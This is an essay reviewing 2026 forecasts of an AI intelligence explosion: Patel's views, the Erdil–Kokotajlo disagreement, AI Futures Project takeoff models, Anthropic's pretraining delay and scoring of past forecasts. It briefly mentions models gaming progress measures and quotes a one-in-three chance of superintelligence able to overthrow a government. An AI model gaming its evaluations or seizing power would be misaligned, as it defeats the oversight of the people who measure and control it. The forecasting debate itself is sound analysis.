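Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. He thinks automated research would then produce so much progress in one year that AI would equal or beat the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

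Patel was struck by how suddenly models improved at mathematics. They improved mainly at settling well-defined questions, and Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel agrees but replies that models solved the Navier–Stokes problem without that ability. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a machine that only settles conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mostly want a recipe that trains a better model, and they have needed little new theory to find one. Working through thousands of half-promising ideas would therefore be far more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

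The transformer is Patel's main example. Researchers were already using attention, its central mechanism, before the design appeared in 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, even a breakthrough of that size took persistence and wide knowledge more than rare insight. But hindsight makes the invention look easier than it was, because such a history leaves out the equally plausible combinations of ideas that failed, which researchers could rule out only by using compute to test them.

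Many readers objected, and *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) responds to several of them. One reader, who used AI at work every day, saw nothing like the progress described. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but expects narrow progress in AI research to produce general improvement because learning methods carry over between fields, as Forethought also argues. For example, researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and the models proved useful in many other areas. Patel imagines one year of automated research bringing as much progress as the roughly six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which is ambitious but within the range of Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

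Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work is in defining a measure of progress that a model cannot game. Patel suggests measuring a model's loss on unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether it could work out general relativity after reading only text written before 1700.

This is a good answer to the question of whether suitable measures exist, though loss is a poor guide to ability. It does not address how much compute the measures need, which is where the comparison with mathematics is weakest. A computer can check a proof with very little compute, but finding out whether a new method improves a frontier model may take a frontier-sized training run.

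Wu also doubted that AI could produce the data it needs. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without being experts in anything else. Automated researchers could presumably do the same. But public pretraining datasets leave out the demonstrations and training environments that companies buy from specialists. McIntyre, who sells these, finds that the expertise needed to make them is in short supply.

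### Erdil's doubts about fixed resources

Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts that chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel (2026) brought the two together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* and found less disagreement than expected.

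Erdil traces the disagreement to whether there would be a software intelligence explosion, meaning something like ten years of progress in six months. With fixed chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, the feedback loop of AI improving AI software would have to run through many factors of ten before it fizzled out. Erdil does not call this impossible, but thinks the evidence is too thin to justify high confidence.

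Erdil could accept nearly everything Patel writes about mathematics and still not expect a fast takeoff. The results in mathematics show that AI can find many ideas, but Erdil doubts that even a great many ideas would get much more out of the same chips and data. Mathematics is a poor test of this because it needs no large experiments and very little new data. Kokotajlo replies that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would disappear once progress accelerated. They might, but progress would first have to accelerate while AI still had those weaknesses.

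Erdil holds his position despite having high expectations of AI in the near term. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. We would learn more about takeoff from how much practice such an AI needed for each game than from whether it won, since a person can learn to play a new game within hours.

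Full automation and better-than-expert AI are not quite the same thing, but if we treat them alike, Erdil's two figures put about 10 percentage points on each of the next two years and under 3 on each year from 2029 to 2040. This would fit the view that the feedback loop will either work soon or not work on existing hardware at all, in which case progress would have to wait for chips and data to accumulate. Erdil previously expected progress to take longer. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) summarises an interview in which Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected the equivalent milestone in 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible.

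Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects rapid automation of engineering but no takeoff. Lambert thinks models will be superhuman at programming large clusters of chips within a few years, which would make experiments far easier to run, but does not expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature. Patel would say that enough easy experiments do lead to a different kind of model.

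### The AI Futures Project's takeoff model

The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones separately, which makes its view of takeoff easier to infer. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is as good as the best people at AI research and can fully automate it. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* can automate nearly all white-collar work. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, in November 2026 all the group's forecasters thought the first would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave the second a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

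Neither existed in November 2026, so if the second arrives before 2028, AI will have gone from the first to the second in at most a little over a year. These forecasters therefore give a takeoff of about a year or less at least a 35 to 65 percent chance.

Much of their confidence is new and comes from a single source. Eli Lifland's median date for the first milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027, and the group says METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced its update most. METR's range for the speed-up is wide, so it is a weak basis for a three-year revision. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting.

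Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, has also become more worried about the near term. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research the way it has automated mathematics. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that, if nobody slows down, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

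#### Why a six-week delay costs two or three days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In the AI Futures Project's model, however, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

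The estimate assumes that research and development continue during those six weeks. If researchers find better methods in that time, the run that starts in January can use them, and the company loses little. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, although Amodei says this will make up for only some of the lost time.

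The figure follows from the model's assumption about where progress comes from, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption. If Nesov is right that better methods depend on ever larger training runs, postponing a run by six weeks could delay progress by something closer to six weeks. The estimate also covers only the postponed run. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, which could slow research too.

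In the same model, restricting which AI does the research has much larger effects. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait for every improved model throughout a takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Because the second milestone is delayed more in both cases, the wait would lengthen the takeoff as well as postpone its start.

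Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model and got similar results, with a 14-day wait delaying superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their agreement with Lifland confirms the model's output but does not independently test whether the model is right.

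### Todd's scoring of past forecasts

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July, at least five months early. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a best score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but models reached 94 percent by September. The gap between those scores overstates his error because scores climb steeply in the middle of a benchmark's range. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, with a steepness of 0.2, going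 from 32 to 94 percent takes about 17 points of ability, or roughly 15 months at the recent pace.

The past misses do not show that people who doubt a fast takeoff are making the same mistake. Every forecast Todd scored covered a period in which people still directed the research and companies kept adding chips. A takeoff on fixed hardware depends on r and σ, and neither revenue nor a mathematics score measures them. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many businesses adopt AI. The misses were not independent either, since most of them could have been caused by a single surprise, the faster progress after reasoning models arrived.

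The record justifies moving forecasters' arrival dates earlier, particularly those of superforecasters. It also gives some reason to trust the people who expected more progress, though their record is mixed too, as the scenario *AI 2027* shows. The *AI 2027* team calculates that if METR is right about Anthropic, AI's speed-up of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the same scenario greatly overestimated the length of tasks that AI can complete in real work at OpenAI, and that the gap widened between June and October. Both could be true, since METR measured research that AI mostly assists and Naam's figures are for AI working alone. METR's speed-up is more relevant to takeoff.

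Nobody can score a forecast of takeoff until AI reaches expert level, and even then one outcome would be limited evidence about which forecasters to trust. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, warns against treating forecasters as discredited if 2027 passes quietly, because events should arrive later than a well-calibrated forecaster's median half the time. Suppose someone gives Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts equal weight today, and takes their chances of an explosion before 2029 to be 50 and 20 percent. The weight on Kokotajlo's forecast should fall from 50 to 38 percent if no explosion happens by then, and rise to 71 percent if one does.
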